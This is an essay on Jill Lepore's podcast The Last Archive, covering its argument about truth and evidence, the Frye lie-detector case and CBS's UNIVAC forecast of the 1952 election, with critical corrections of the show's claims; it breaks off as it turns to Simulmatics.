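# Jill Lepore's podcast The Last Archive on truth, evidence, data and machines

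## The podcast and its argument about how knowledge changed

*The Last Archive* is an American history podcast about how people know what they know, and why so many now doubt that they can know anything. The historian Jill Lepore created it for Pushkin Industries, an audio company founded by the journalists Jacob Weisberg and Malcolm Gladwell, and the first episode came out in May 2020. She built the first season as a murder mystery with truth as the victim. Her cases come mostly from the past century of American history, and several involve machines: the lie detector, a computer that forecast a presidential election, a proposed federal data bank that was never built, and a company that simulated voters.

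Lepore teaches history and law at Harvard University and writes for *The New Yorker*. She started out as a historian of colonial America, and her first book won the Bancroft Prize, a major award for American history. According to an essay on her career in *The Point*, she has written dozens of pieces for the magazine since 2005, on subjects from Thomas Paine to Wonder Woman.

In its listing for *The Last Archive*, Pushkin Industries bills the show as background to a "post-truth moment". Post-truth here means that people no longer share ways of settling what is true. Lepore loosely dates the public's preoccupation with post-truth to 2005, when the comedian Stephen Colbert coined the word "truthiness", but she thinks its history goes back much further.

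### From a law course to a whodunit

That longer history began as a class. Martha Minow, then dean of Harvard Law School, asked Lepore to teach there, and Lepore designed a seminar on what counts as proof and how that has changed. She compares law, science, journalism and history, each of which has its own rules of evidence for deciding what counts as proof. In Harvard Law School's *In this seminar, Jill Lepore probes how the law treats evidence*, she traces the rules of both journalists and historians back to those of lawyers. The syllabus that Lepore (2018) wrote for *The History of Evidence* starts with confession, torture and trial by ordeal, moves on to the fact, the archive, the detective and the expert witness, and covers DNA and data near the end. Harvard Law School's course listing, *The History of Evidence*, shows the seminar still running in spring 2026.

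Pushkin then asked her for a podcast. In the Harvard Gazette's *Tracking down a murderer*, she called the result "a fairly close adaptation" of the course. She brought in Ben Naddaff-Hafrey, a former student who had written his undergraduate thesis on Orson Welles and the psychology of 1930s radio. They worked with the producer Sophie Crane McKibben. The detective plot came from the files of an old murder case that Lepore had found in the law school's library. Trying to solve the case "kind of recapitulated the whole history of how we know things", she said in an interview that History News Network excerpted in *Who Killed Truth?*.

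Each episode opens with footsteps and a creaking door, as Lepore enters an archive where "the known things go". The imaginary archive was Naddaff-Hafrey's idea, as Lepore (2022) recalled in *The Lost Archive*. The real one is a bedroom closet with a microphone and some old coats in it, according to Pushkin Industries' *Teaching The Last Archive*. The producers play recordings of the past where they exist. Otherwise, a troupe called the Foolproof Players performs the documents in the style of a 1930s radio drama, and the producers make the tape sound old. Many of the sound effects also date from that period. Pushkin Industries' *Making The Last Archive* describes how the team tracked down the daughter of Harry Gennett Jr., who had recorded zoo animals, wolves and slowed-down shotguns for theatres and radio in the 1930s, and had her shellac discs digitised.

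The makers give two reasons for keeping to the last hundred years. They think ideas about truth began to topple about a century ago, and recorded sound became common at about the same time. But a show that needs old recordings would have begun its story around 1920 whatever had happened to truth, so the starting date is weak evidence that those ideas began to topple then. The makers partly concede this, and call the date their "gambit".

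### Seasons and authorship

| Season | Released | Episodes | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May to July 2020 | 10 | Jill Lepore |
| 2 | 2021 | 9 | Jill Lepore |
| 3 | October to December 2022 | 8 | Jill Lepore |
| 4 | June to July 2023 | 6 | Ben Naddaff-Hafrey |

The first season is about truth and the second is about doubt. In the second, Lepore wanted to present scepticism as a good thing and then ask how much of it is too much. That season runs from the 1925 Scopes trial about the teaching of evolution to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Before the third season, Pushkin launched *The Last Archivist*, a series for paying subscribers in which Lepore talks with librarians and collectors.

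Naddaff-Hafrey, rather than Lepore, wrote and hosted season 4, so anyone quoting the season on artificial intelligence is quoting his argument. Lepore is credited as an executive producer on *Player Piano*, his episode about a composer's attempt to automate songwriting.

Lepore has since returned as a guest. In May 2024 she and Naddaff-Hafrey made a special on the seventieth anniversary of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. That year Pushkin Industries also released reruns, along with a new conversation about post-truth and the coming election, in *The Returns*. The last substantial item in the feed is an episode of *X Man*, Lepore's series about Elon Musk, on a century of stories about robot rebellions. My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de The Last Archive* dates it 30 March 2025. The feed has since carried a promotional excerpt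 from another Pushkin host's book, and Play Podcasts' directory entry, *The Last Archive*, lists the show as apparently on hiatus or wound down. Lepore's audiobook *Who Killed Truth?* (2023) reuses episodes of the podcast, so it is not independent evidence for anything in them.

### Mystery, fact, numbers, data

Lepore told the Harvard Gazette that the larger argument of season 1 is that "the elemental unit of knowledge", her phrase for the basic form knowledge takes in a period, changed from the mystery to the fact, then to numbers, and then to data. Each change also moves the right to judge from one group to another, which gives the argument its political force.

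A mystery, in this scheme, is something God knows and people do not. Lepore's standard example is the ordeal of the bier, which she described in a lecture covered in The Justice's *Author delivers lecture on history of evidence* (2015). Medieval courts brought an accused murderer near the corpse, and if it bled, he was guilty. Nobody weighed anything. The people present watched for a sign, and God gave the verdict. (According to the newspaper, Lepore called the bier for years the "only way" to get judicial proof across Europe. That is too strong: her own syllabus includes a book on trial by fire and water.)

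Lepore defines facts as "things humans can prove", a definition that Michel Baudin's blog (2023) quotes and disputes. Under this definition, a human being decides what counts as a fact, and in law that person is an ordinary member of a jury. Lepore sees the same shift at the founding of the United States. Brain Pickings' *These Truths* excerpts her history of the country, in which she says that Benjamin Franklin crossed out "sacred & undeniable" in Jefferson's draft of the Declaration of Independence and wrote "self-evident". The edit replaced truths that belong to religion with truths open to anyone who looks.

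Episode 1, "The Clue of the Blue Bottle", is about this second stage. In the spring of 1919, Lucina Broadwell, a married mother of three, was found bound, gagged and strangled in a garden in Barre, Vermont. James R. Wood, a private detective from Boston, identified George Long as a suspect from a man's handkerchief with a laundry mark, some tyre tracks and a gold watch. These were clues, traces of an event that no witness had described, and they proved nothing until someone reasoned from them. The jury heard that reasoning and convicted Long of second-degree murder, which made his guilt a fact in law.

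Lepore considers the blue bottle, which had to do with contraception, important to the conviction. The Justice identified it as a bottle of birth control pills, which cannot be right, since the pill did not reach American pharmacies until 1960. The jurors could consider the bottle as evidence, but newspapers were under different rules and could not print what the jurors had heard, because the Comstock Act of 1873 treated contraception as obscene.

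Lepore thinks the trial's emphasis on physical traces produced a circumstantial case with too little about motive. She cites Wood's view that everything depended on whether Broadwell or Long was easier to find contemptible. For much of the period, only men could sit on juries. If the age of the fact had these flaws, the decline since then may be smaller than the question "Who killed truth?" suggests.

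The third stage is numbers, which people get by counting and measuring. Lepore assigns numbers to the social sciences, facts to the humanities and data to the natural sciences, in remarks that ArtsJournal excerpted in *Jill Lepore*. Temperature, for example, went from a quality people observe to a quantity they measure, according to an essay on the history of facts in The New Atlantis. That essay counts the change as part of the rise of the fact, so the border between Lepore's second and third stages is not a firm one. With numbers, the right to judge begins to move toward people with training. A juror can look at a handkerchief and decide whose it is, but she needs to know how the statistician counted to judge whether a table of crime statistics supports a conclusion drawn from it.

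Data, the last stage, are machine-readable records in quantities too large for a person to read. Lepore dates the conversion of facts into data for machines to as early as the 1930s. Whoever has the machine now decides what is true, and a citizen who doubts the result has little to inspect. Citizens, who were the ones who knew things when facts were the standard, have also become something for others to know about. In the show's notes on the 1952 election, the producers ask, if a computer and a targeted advertisement can both predict what voters will do, "can voters really know things for themselves after all?" Lepore thinks people who are told often enough that they are predictable stop trusting their own judgement. This psychological claim would need its own evidence, because a person whose vote is easy to predict may still have excellent reasons for it.

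It is unclear how literally Lepore means the sequence. In 2020 she spoke of one unit giving way to the next. "The Data Delusion", her *New Yorker* essay of March 2023, pictures all the world's knowledge in a filing cabinet with four drawers, according to the Klingenstein Center's summary, which would mean that the four kinds of knowledge exist at the same time. Her remarks in ArtsJournal suggest a way to reconcile the two accounts. She says there that prestige moves from facts to numbers to data. On that reading, courts and newspapers still produce facts, but people find data more persuasive. This thesis is more modest than the murder of truth, and it is probably the one to test.

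Lepore was making this argument before the podcast, and before the 2016 election made "post-truth" a common word. Her lecture "Bodies of Evidence: The Rise and Fall of the Fact", given at Brandeis University in March 2015, already included the bier, the Broadwell murder and the bottle. As The Justice reported it, though, the threat she described was different. She worried about photographs and clues that take a person out of context, and about the internet multiplying them. She concluded that a Lucina Broadwell murdered today "would be faceless and factless. She would be evidence." In her 2016 *New Yorker* essay *After the Fact*, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, she declared that "the era of the fact" was "coming to an end". By 2018 her syllabus had a week on data, followed by a final week titled "After the Fact".

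### Re-enactment in a show about evidence

Lepore worries about evidence torn from its context, yet she hires actors and adds the sound of wolves. She defends this by pointing to what documents leave out. In the episode on the novelist Ralph Ellison, she tells listeners, "You can't make things up", but adds that a historian must try to picture them, using imagination where the evidence is patchy. Dramatization is also practical, because many of the people who would never read a trial transcript will listen to one.

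The makers are fairly open about the method. They list their sources on the episode pages, and they ask students whether the re-creations are acceptable and what rules they would make instead. Their own rule is not to pass off anything fake as real, but they also say they want the fake to sound as real as it can. These aims conflict because the disclosure is on a website that people usually aren't looking at while they listen. One inspiration the team names is Welles's *War of the Worlds*, a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that is famous because some listeners took it for news.

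Listeners disagreed about the style. In Apple Podcasts reviews from 2020 collected by Chartable, "leonard woolf" called the "faux dramatization a huge mistake" that made the stories matter less, while "NewArchivist" loved the "beautiful engrossing sound effects". Another reviewer distrusted Lepore's Harvard and New York background and thought the podcast was biased. The history podcast *BackStory* ran the episode *The Clue of the Blue Bottle* that June.

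A longer critique, *The Chaos of Uncertainty*, examines the first four episodes and argues that the dusty imaginary archive lends authority to things no archive contains. Some of its examples are slight. Lepore invents the radio that plays while Ellison packs a suitcase, but she tells the audience almost at once that she has no idea whether he had it on. Broadwell's letter is a more serious case. An actor reads it aloud, but what survives is Wood's note of what a friend told him she remembered of a letter she had since destroyed. Lepore explains this on air but still treats the letter as an insight into the events before the murder, and third-hand memory is too unreliable to support that.

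The critique is strongest on tone. In the second episode, an actor plays the judge at the murder trial of James Frye, a young Black man whose lawyer wanted to put a lie detector test in evidence. The words come from the transcript, but the podcast adds a sneer to the judge's voice and ominous music under it, which influence what the listener thinks of him. *The Chaos of Uncertainty* also objects that Frye gets little attention once the episode focuses on the test's colourful inventor, William Moulton Marston.

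## The lie detector and the trial of James Frye

Episode 2, "Detection of Deception", is about William Moulton Marston, a lawyer with a Harvard doctorate in psychology who thought a machine could do part of a jury's work. In March 1922 he was teaching legal psychology at American University in Washington when a young man knocked at the door and handed him an envelope. While Marston pretended to read the message inside, the visitor took out a long green-handled knife, scraped his gloved thumb with the blade, and left. Marston told his eighteen students, all lawyers, that the visitor had been playing a part, and asked them to write down everything they had seen.

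Marston had counted 147 details that they could have reported. On average they got about 34 (23%) right and two wrong, and nobody mentioned the knife.

Lepore's episode presents the 23% as the lawyers' accuracy, but Marston (1924), in *Studies in Testimony*, called it "completeness". The lawyers missed most of what happened, but 94% of the details they reported were right, which is what Marston meant by accuracy. Their accuracy fell to 83% when he asked them neutral questions and to 76% when he cross-examined them.

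Marston then gave the typed testimony to people who had not been in the room. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence law, acted as judge and recovered 37% of the details. A jury of women students recovered 27% and a jury of men 23%. Marston concluded that one trained person finds facts better than a jury does. One judge is weak evidence for that, especially one as expert as Wigmore. In a second round, a newspaper reporter beat the better of her two juries by more than Wigmore had beaten his, so legal training may not explain Wigmore's result.

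A larger problem with using this experiment to argue for a lie detector is that all the students were honest. A witness who failed to see a knife would pass any test for lying, and the jury would still not hear about the knife.

### How Marston's test worked

Marston had begun his research as an undergraduate in Hugo Münsterberg's psychology laboratory at Harvard. He put a cuff on the subject's arm and measured systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, while he asked questions. The theory was that lying takes effort, unlike telling the truth, and brings a fear of discovery, which raises the pressure.

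Honest people are also afraid of being tested, so Marston relied on how blood pressure changed during questioning. A truthful person's was supposed to start high and fall, while a liar's would rise as the questions came closer to what he was hiding. But an innocent man accused of murder may well grow more frightened when the questions reach the murder. Some liars' blood pressure also hardly changed. John Larson, who pioneered lie detection in police work, offered around 1922 to send Marston records of such cases, according to the psychiatry journal article *Frye's Backstory* (2014). The modern polygraph records several bodily signs at once, as Ross (2022) explains in *To Tell the Truth*, but an examiner still has to infer from those signs whether someone is lying.

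The alternatives to the lie detector in 1922 were not good either. Police used the "third degree", which could mean beating a suspect until he confessed, whereas a blood-pressure cuff hurt nobody. Jurors judged witnesses by a blush or a look in the eyes. Marston thought an expert with a measurement would do better than the police or the jurors. But police could also use the cuff to threaten a suspect, by telling him he had failed and pressing him to confess.

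Marston reported very high accuracy for his test. In 1917 he tested twenty defendants in Boston and said that later evidence had confirmed his judgement every time. Lepore (2015), in *On Evidence*, a *Yale Law Journal* essay on the Frye case, finds that record suspicious. At an army camp the next year, officers using his test on suspects in a staged theft were right in 26 of 35 cases, while Marston, who only read the charts, was right in 34. He later claimed 97 correct results in 100 criminal cases, a figure repeated in the National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring suspected that the success came from Marston rather than the test, which would make the test useless to a court that had to rely on another examiner.

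### Frye's confession and trial

On the Saturday after Thanksgiving in 1920, someone shot Robert W. Brown in the front hall of his Washington house. Brown was a doctor, the president of an insurance company and, according to Lepore, the richest Black man in the city. His family and his company offered $1,000 for the killer.

The following August, the police were holding James Alphonso Frye, a young Black man, for a robbery. John R. Francis, a dentist Frye sometimes worked for, told them that Frye had admitted killing Brown. Frye then confessed. He said he had gone to Brown for medicine, could not pay for it, and fired during the struggle that followed.

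Frye later retracted his confession. He said that Francis and a detective had talked him into it by telling him that the police would drop the robbery charge, that the murder charge would collapse because he had an alibi, and that he would get a share of the reward. He also said that Francis was the real killer. But his alibi had weakened by the time of the trial. The woman whose house he said he had been visiting was dying, and his lawyers could only read out her statement. A second woman, who he said had been with him, never testified.

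Frye's lawyers, Richard Mattingly and Lester Wood, therefore needed another way to show that the confession was false. On 10 June 1922 Marston tested Frye in jail and concluded that his claim of innocence was true. On 20 July the lawyers offered Marston as an expert witness, but Chief Justice Walter McCoy refused to hear him.

McCoy gave several reasons. The jury had to decide whether Frye had told the truth on the stand that week, and a test from June could not settle that. Judging witnesses was also the jurors' job: "That is what the jury is for." McCoy argued that if the science was sound, the court ought to test every witness. He would wait until it was as dependable as the telephone. He admitted that he had spent less than five minutes on Marston's papers. Even so, he correctly noted that the judge in one of the Boston cases had received other information besides the test result, so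 that judge's decision could not confirm the test.

Prosecutors had two witnesses who placed Frye at Brown's house on the night of the killing. The jury took less than an hour to convict him of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life. Marston later said the test had saved Frye from execution, because the jurors heard the lawyers offer it. That is possible, but Frye's confession described a struggle, which would also explain the lesser verdict.

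Frye won parole on 17 June 1939. Lepore says he had served more than eighteen years, but she dates his arrest to August 1921, which makes it slightly less than eighteen. He kept asking for a pardon but never got one.

In a happier version of the story, which has been around for decades, another man confesses and Frye goes free after three years. That would make the judge's caution look like a terrible mistake. Fisher (2012) retells this version as a myth that the law professor James Starrs had disputed. Starrs (1982), in *A Still-Life Watercolor*, checked the trial records, found that the facts had become badly distorted, and thought Frye was probably guilty.

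### The ruling and what it leaves out

The appeal court ruled on 3 December 1923. Justice Van Orsdel wrote that a scientific idea passes through a "twilight zone" between experiment and proof, and that it is hard to say when it comes out. He required the scientific principle behind an expert's conclusion to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", a rule that became the Frye test. He took the relevant fields to be physiology and psychology, and found that Marston's test had not yet gained that acceptance.

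The court left it to scientists to decide whether the test worked, but didn't say how many of them must agree or who belongs to the field. A field made up of lie-detector examiners would presumably accept lie detectors. Still, the court seems to have been right that the test lacked general acceptance. In 1927 the legal scholar C. T. McCormick asked 88 psychologists whether such tests were accurate enough for courts to consider. Of the 38 who gave an opinion, 18 said yes, 13 said no and 7 were doubtful.

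Lepore's scheme, in which numbers replace facts and experts replace jurors, suggests the court would accept the lie detector evidence. Instead, the court excluded it and left the jury to decide whether Frye was lying. But the case gave scientists a say in what later juries could hear. In a 1977 ruling quoted on Harvard Wiki, the Michigan Supreme Court called such experts "a kind of technical jury" that must approve a procedure before the ordinary jury can use it.

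Van Orsdel's opinion is 669 words long, cites no scientific work and never names Marston. Lepore complains that lawyers have studied it for a century without knowing what happened. She found in the archives that Mattingly and Wood were students in Marston's course that spring. She thinks Marston and his students were using Frye as a test case, in the hope of reaching the Supreme Court. Marston's letters support her, since he told Wigmore that they had not expected a lower court to admit the test. Earlier writers had assumed that the lawyers went looking for an expert, and *Frye's Backstory* still tells it that way. The appeal rested entirely on the lie detector, which Frye came to regret. Mattingly regretted it too, or at least regretted how the case had ended, and he left the law for medicine partly because of what had happened to Frye.

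Federal agents arrested Marston for fraud in March 1923, within a week of Frye's lawyers filing the appeal. Attorney at Law Magazine's *Fryed* puts the arrest after the ruling, too late to have affected it. Prosecutors alleged that he had lied about the finances of a fabric company he had founded and had hidden $400 when it went bankrupt. They dropped the charges in January 1924, a month after Frye lost the appeal.

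Lepore suggests that Marston's arrest may explain why the ruling is so short and cryptic. This is a guess, as she more or less acknowledges, since the judges left no record of what they thought about the arrest. They hardly needed the scandal to reach their decision, because McCoy had rejected Marston's lie detector test before the arrest, and the prosecutors could cite a Harvard law professor who had written that courts should wait until such tests were proven. Lepore also asks whether the Frye test would have lasted so long if people had known the facts behind it. I suspect it would have, because a rule for screening experts can be useful to a court even if the first expert it kept out was a rogue.

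### Race and crime statistics

Lepore also interviews the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad about the use of crime statistics against Black Americans. His book *The Condemnation of Blackness* (2010) traces the practice to the 1890 census, in which Black people made up about 12% of the population and 30% of the prisoners. White writers treated the difference as a measure of Black character, but a prison count also depends on whom the police arrest and whom the courts convict.

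Her essay reports that a psychologist gave Frye an intelligence test, and that his own lawyers told the appeal court he had scored above "the average draft negro". In 1918, after surgical instruments were stolen from a government building in Washington, officials had Marston give his blood-pressure test to eighteen Black messengers who could have entered the room. Someone had apparently picked the suspects by race before the testing began. The test failed, and Marston never published the results in a journal.

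Frye blamed prejudice for his conviction. In 1943 he wrote that race played "an important part" in Washington, and that its courts were no exception. *Race, Gatekeeping, Magical Words, and the Rules of Evidence* (Capers, 2023) places the Frye test in a long history of race in American evidence law, which is not apparent from the wording of the federal rules. None of this shows how the jurors reached their verdict. They had a detailed confession and two witnesses before them, and no one has reported that they were shown crime statistics.

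### Marston's honesty and the polygraph's accuracy

After the arrest, Marston lost his post at American University, and his academic career never really recovered. In 1941 he created Wonder Woman, whose magic lasso forces people to tell the truth. In a 1945 newspaper strip she gets her evidence past a bumbling judge who looks rather like McCoy.

Before that, Marston advertised razor blades for Gillette. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector* quotes his 1938 advertisements, which promised "the naked truth about razor blades!" Marston claimed that his lie detector showed that more than nine in ten men preferred Gillette. According to the episode, the FBI had someone repeat the test, who found that five in ten did. This is better evidence against him than the fraud charges, which never came to trial. In 1927 he had himself warned that courts would soon discredit lie detection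 if they treated it as a "patent medicine".

His honesty mattered a lot in 1922 because most of the evidence for his test came from him. It matters much less now that others have studied lie detection. The National Academies' panel reviewed 57 polygraph studies and found that tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth well above chance, but well short of perfectly, when the people tested aren't trained to beat them.

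How far a polygraph result can be trusted also depends on what share of the people tested are lying. The panel imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph set to catch eight of the ten. About 1,600 innocent employees would also fail, so only one failure in 200 would be a spy. A criminal suspect is more likely to be guilty, since there is usually some reason to suspect him already. If half of a group of suspects were guilty, then at the same error rates about one in five of those who passed would be guilty. Even at those rates, Frye's pass would have been some evidence of his innocence, but Marston's single measurement had no such body of research behind it.

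The polygraph can be useful to police even if it isn't accurate, because suspects who believe in it sometimes confess. But the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which Coffee or Die describes, stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants.

### Daubert and AI lie detection

For decades the Frye test applied almost only to criminal cases, according to Bernstein's *Frye, Frye, Again* (2001). It then became central to lawsuits over toxic products. In one of these, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Federal judges now have to assess whether a method is reliable by considering whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists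 have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and what standards control its use. General acceptance is still a factor, but it no longer decides the matter.

Daubert thus moved the decision from the scientific field to the judge. Faigman, a legal scholar, points out that judges are lawyers, who are not known for their skill in science. The change did not solve the problem of bad science either. Hilbert (2023), in *The Disappointing History of Science in the Courtroom*, still describes an "ongoing crisis" of junk science in criminal trials. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the standard.

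State courts can choose their own rule. In 2015 Lepore, drawing on Bernstein, counted fifteen states and the District of Columbia that still used the Frye test. The District, where the rule began, dropped it in 2016 and Maryland in 2020, but New York has kept it.

Lie detectors have done badly under both rules. *Frye's Backstory* counted 29 states that excluded polygraph results and 15 that allowed them if both sides agreed beforehand, while New Mexico admitted them routinely. In 2010 a New York court applied Frye to exclude a lie test based on brain scans, and in 2012 a federal appeal court upheld the exclusion of another under Daubert.

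An AI lie detector would raise much the same questions. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Early results with language models were poor. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported that models judging short interrogations caught about 86% of lies but recognised only about 20% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the models would be right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Newer models may do better, but even an accurate one would face McCoy's other objection, because judges are still reluctant to let an expert or a machine tell jurors whom to believe.

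## Computers that predict voters: UNIVAC and Simulmatics

*Project X* (2020), the fifth episode of The Last Archive, is about machines and methods for predicting how an electorate will vote. On 4 November 1952, when the Republican general Dwight Eisenhower beat Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic governor of Illinois, CBS used a computer to forecast the result on live television. Eisenhower's campaign had also run the first television advertisements to feature a presidential candidate. The producers call that election night "ground zero" for post-truth politics. Pushkin Industries chose this episode to open its election-year reruns in February 2024.

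Lepore learned the computer story from the dissertation of Ira Chinoy, a former *Washington Post* reporter who teaches journalism at the University of Maryland. In *Battle of the Brains*, Chinoy (2010) compared the full CBS broadcast with the papers and memories of the people involved. His research supports the outline of her account but makes parts of it less dramatic.

### What CBS and Remington Rand wanted

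Remington Rand made office equipment and was trying to sell UNIVAC, a $600,000 computer the size of a small truck. The Census Bureau had bought one, but hardly anyone else seemed to need it. An election broadcast would show it to millions of people.

CBS wanted to name the winner before its rivals did. It also remembered 1948, when pollsters and reporters expected Thomas Dewey to beat President Truman and the *Chicago Tribune* wrongly reported that he had. Sig Mickelson, who ran news at CBS television, later wrote that he had hoped for speed, publicity and better ratings against NBC, which was much larger.

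Lepore adds that CBS wanted a scapegoat in case it called the race wrongly. The broadcast doesn't fit this claim very well, because early in the evening the correspondent Charles Collingwood told viewers that if UNIVAC gave a wrong answer, the people who had prepared it would be at fault. Mickelson worried that viewers would ridicule CBS for trusting a machine.

UNIVAC weighed 16,000 pounds, so it stayed in Philadelphia. In the New York studio, Collingwood sat in front of a dummy console whose lights blinked on a timer. Lepore later compares television advertisements to this fake computer. But CBS partly admitted the trick. Collingwood said that UNIVAC "lives down in Philadelphia", and the network showed live pictures of the real machine.

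The forecasting method was fairly simple. Remington Rand's team stored the state results of the 1944 and 1948 elections by the hour they came in. As new returns arrived, the program compared them with the returns at the same hour in those years and applied any swing to places that had not reported yet. If Eisenhower was running well ahead of Dewey's 1948 pace in the early states, for example, the program would predict that he would do better than Dewey in the later ones too. Max Woodbury, the statistician who worked out the formulas, formally joined the project only four weeks before the election.

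### Election night, hour by hour

Collingwood first asked UNIVAC for a prediction at about 8:20 p.m. and got no answer. "You're a very impolite machine, I must say," he told it. Lepore says there was no answer because Remington Rand had decided to withhold a forecast of an Eisenhower landslide. The company did withhold such a forecast, but almost certainly later, because the forecast used about 3.4 million votes and CBS had counted only about 1.2 million by 8:30.

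Participants disagree on whether the landslide forecast came at 8:30 or 9:15, but the later time fits the vote count better. The forecast gave Eisenhower 438 electoral votes and Stevenson 93, with odds of at least 100 to 1 that Eisenhower would win. The team in Philadelphia did not believe it. Polls before election day had shown a closer race (Lepore mentions exit polls, which seems to be a slip). The forecast also gave Eisenhower southern states that Democrats usually won, and many states had not yet reported any votes.

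The team looked for a programming error and found none. They then weakened the part of the program that applied the swing to places without returns. Chinoy found no clear evidence that anyone at CBS knew about the first forecast.

| Time | Eisenhower | Stevenson | What viewers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 or 9:15 p.m. | 438 | 93 | Nothing until about 12:30 a.m. |
| About 10:30 p.m. | 314 | 217 | Broadcast at once |
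| About 11:30 p.m. | 270 | 261 | Broadcast at once |
| Just before midnight | 424 | 107 | Broadcast at once |
| Actual result | 442 | 89 | |

The 10:30 forecast gave viewers little new information, since CBS already showed Eisenhower leading in states worth more than 290 electoral votes. An hour later, UNIVAC predicted that Eisenhower and Stevenson would win 24 states each, with Stevenson ahead in the popular vote. Someone in the studio said, "Aw, come on!" and Collingwood joked that UNIVAC was starting to act like a pollster.

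The CBS commentator Edward R. Murrow had already said the election was over by the time the forecast again showed a landslide. At about 12:30 Arthur Draper of Remington Rand told viewers about the earlier forecast his team had held back. "It was right, we were wrong," he said. Lepore says CBS announced the early forecast just before midnight, confusing it with the new one.

Draper was right about the winner and the scale of the victory. The forecast missed the electoral vote by only four, but that was partly luck, because it got at least six states wrong. Stevenson won nine states worth 89 votes, while the forecast gave him five states worth 93. At least one of those five must have been a state he lost, so the forecast must have given Eisenhower at least five of the nine that Stevenson won. It also had Eisenhower winning the popular vote by about 27 percentage points, when his real margin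 was a little over ten.

The team's caution was also more reasonable than Draper made it sound. They were exhausted and had not had time to test the whole procedure on past elections, and a surprising result from an untested program is often a mistake.

The UNIVAC team could have checked the computer's forecast by listening to the radio. The *Hartford Courant* had called Connecticut for Eisenhower at 7:40. At 8:35 the analyst Samuel Lubell predicted on CBS radio that Eisenhower would break the Democratic hold on the South, and joked that he was ahead of UNIVAC. Chinoy points out that the team compared the forecast with their own expectations when they could have used what reporters were finding.

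NBC also had a computer, the desk-sized Monrobot, and aired its analysis shortly after 10 p.m., before UNIVAC's was aired. Lepore doesn't mention the Monrobot. The Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024), an account of a talk by Chinoy, attributes the familiar version of the night, in which the computer predicted the result correctly and people were too timid to believe it, to Remington Rand's publicity.

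### Selling Eisenhower

Lepore puts more blame on the advertising man Rosser Reeves than on the computer. "If we here in the last archive are wondering who killed truth," she says, "I'm looking at you, Rosser Reeves." Reeves wrote the slogan that M&M's melt "in your mouth, not in your hand". He believed that an advertisement should make one specific promise that no competitor was making, and that political speeches had too many ideas for television.

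He had assistants read Eisenhower's speeches, which he found dreary, and list the topics the general favoured. The pollster George Gallup told him which three did best with voters: corruption, high prices and taxes, and war. Eisenhower recorded forty answers in one day in Manhattan, reading from huge posters so he could leave his glasses off. A few days later the crew had tourists ask the questions he had already answered. The finished spots, called *Eisenhower Answers America*, looked like conversations between a candidate and ordinary voters, which is a more troubling deception than a dummy computer.

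Reeves also hired Michael Levin to work out where to run the spots. Levin's plan, *How to Ensure an Eisenhower Victory in November*, divided the electorate into blocs such as farmers, Black voters and the middle class. It aimed to win 49 counties in 12 states that the Republicans had narrowly lost in 1948. Lepore calls this a "smoking gun" of micro-targeted advertising.

The targeting was not very "micro", because a county holds thousands of people who disagree with each other, and everyone watching the same channel sees the same spot. Another pitch in Reeves's files promised to reach sixty million people rather than a select few. Lepore notices that the two documents sound different. She says the "original idea" was to run the spots in the targeted markets, but she doesn't say how closely the campaign followed Levin's list.

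The Republicans spent $1.5 million on television advertising, more than ten times what the Democrats spent. This comparison seems to leave out the airtime for Stevenson's speeches, which each ran for nearly half an hour until the networks cut him off. Stevenson's advisers got hold of the Republican plan and complained to the Federal Communications Commission, which decided nothing could be done.

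Lepore doesn't show that the spots won the election. Eisenhower was one of the most admired men in the country, and he carried 39 of the 48 states, though the plan covered only 12. On election night, the CBS commentator Eric Sevareid credited the win to the Korean War, inflation, corruption and Eisenhower's popularity. The spots dealt with three of those four, so they may have helped. To find out, someone would have to compare the swing in Levin's 49 counties with the swing in similar counties he left out.

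### Does accurate prediction make people cynical?

Lepore raises the episode's main idea near the end. She grants that pollsters, advertising agencies and computers may be able to predict how people vote, and perhaps to change it. She then asks what would happen if "the very accuracy of those predictions" made citizens lose faith in what they see for themselves, and in politics. They might decide that "we behave as predictable consumers, not as individual citizens". A few minutes later, she asserts what she had only asked about, without further evidence: "Citizens had become consumers shopping for the best deal."

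Election night 1952 is an odd example of this effect, because hardly anyone saw an accurate prediction. Remington Rand withheld UNIVAC's accurate early prediction, the pollsters had failed to predict the landslide, and viewers saw UNIVAC's forecast change twice. Murrow told viewers that the American people were "unpredictable", and if they drew any lesson about themselves, it was more likely that one.

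Lepore could reply that the effect took years. But when the American National Election Studies first asked in 1958, about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time or always. Although trust in government differs from trust in one's own judgement, a public cynical about politics would probably have answered differently.

She also treats the computer and the advertising men as doing much the same thing, "running the numbers, coming up with a prediction", but they used the numbers for different purposes. UNIVAC's forecast depended on votes that people had already cast, and a wrong forecast did little more than embarrass CBS. Reeves wanted to change how people voted. A citizen can reasonably object to being manipulated without minding a quick count. Lepore's worry is much stronger as a complaint about Reeves, and that complaint would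 be just as strong if UNIVAC had never existed.

### Simulmatics

In the season's last episode, *Tomorrowland*, Lepore and her producers drive around Silicon Valley in a cherry-red convertible, looking for a company that combined computers with political campaigning. Along the way they see a time capsule from the 1939 World's Fair, old punch cards and the Internet Archive's store of dead web pages. On the episode's page, the producers answer the question of who killed truth with "the fall of the fact, and the rise of data".

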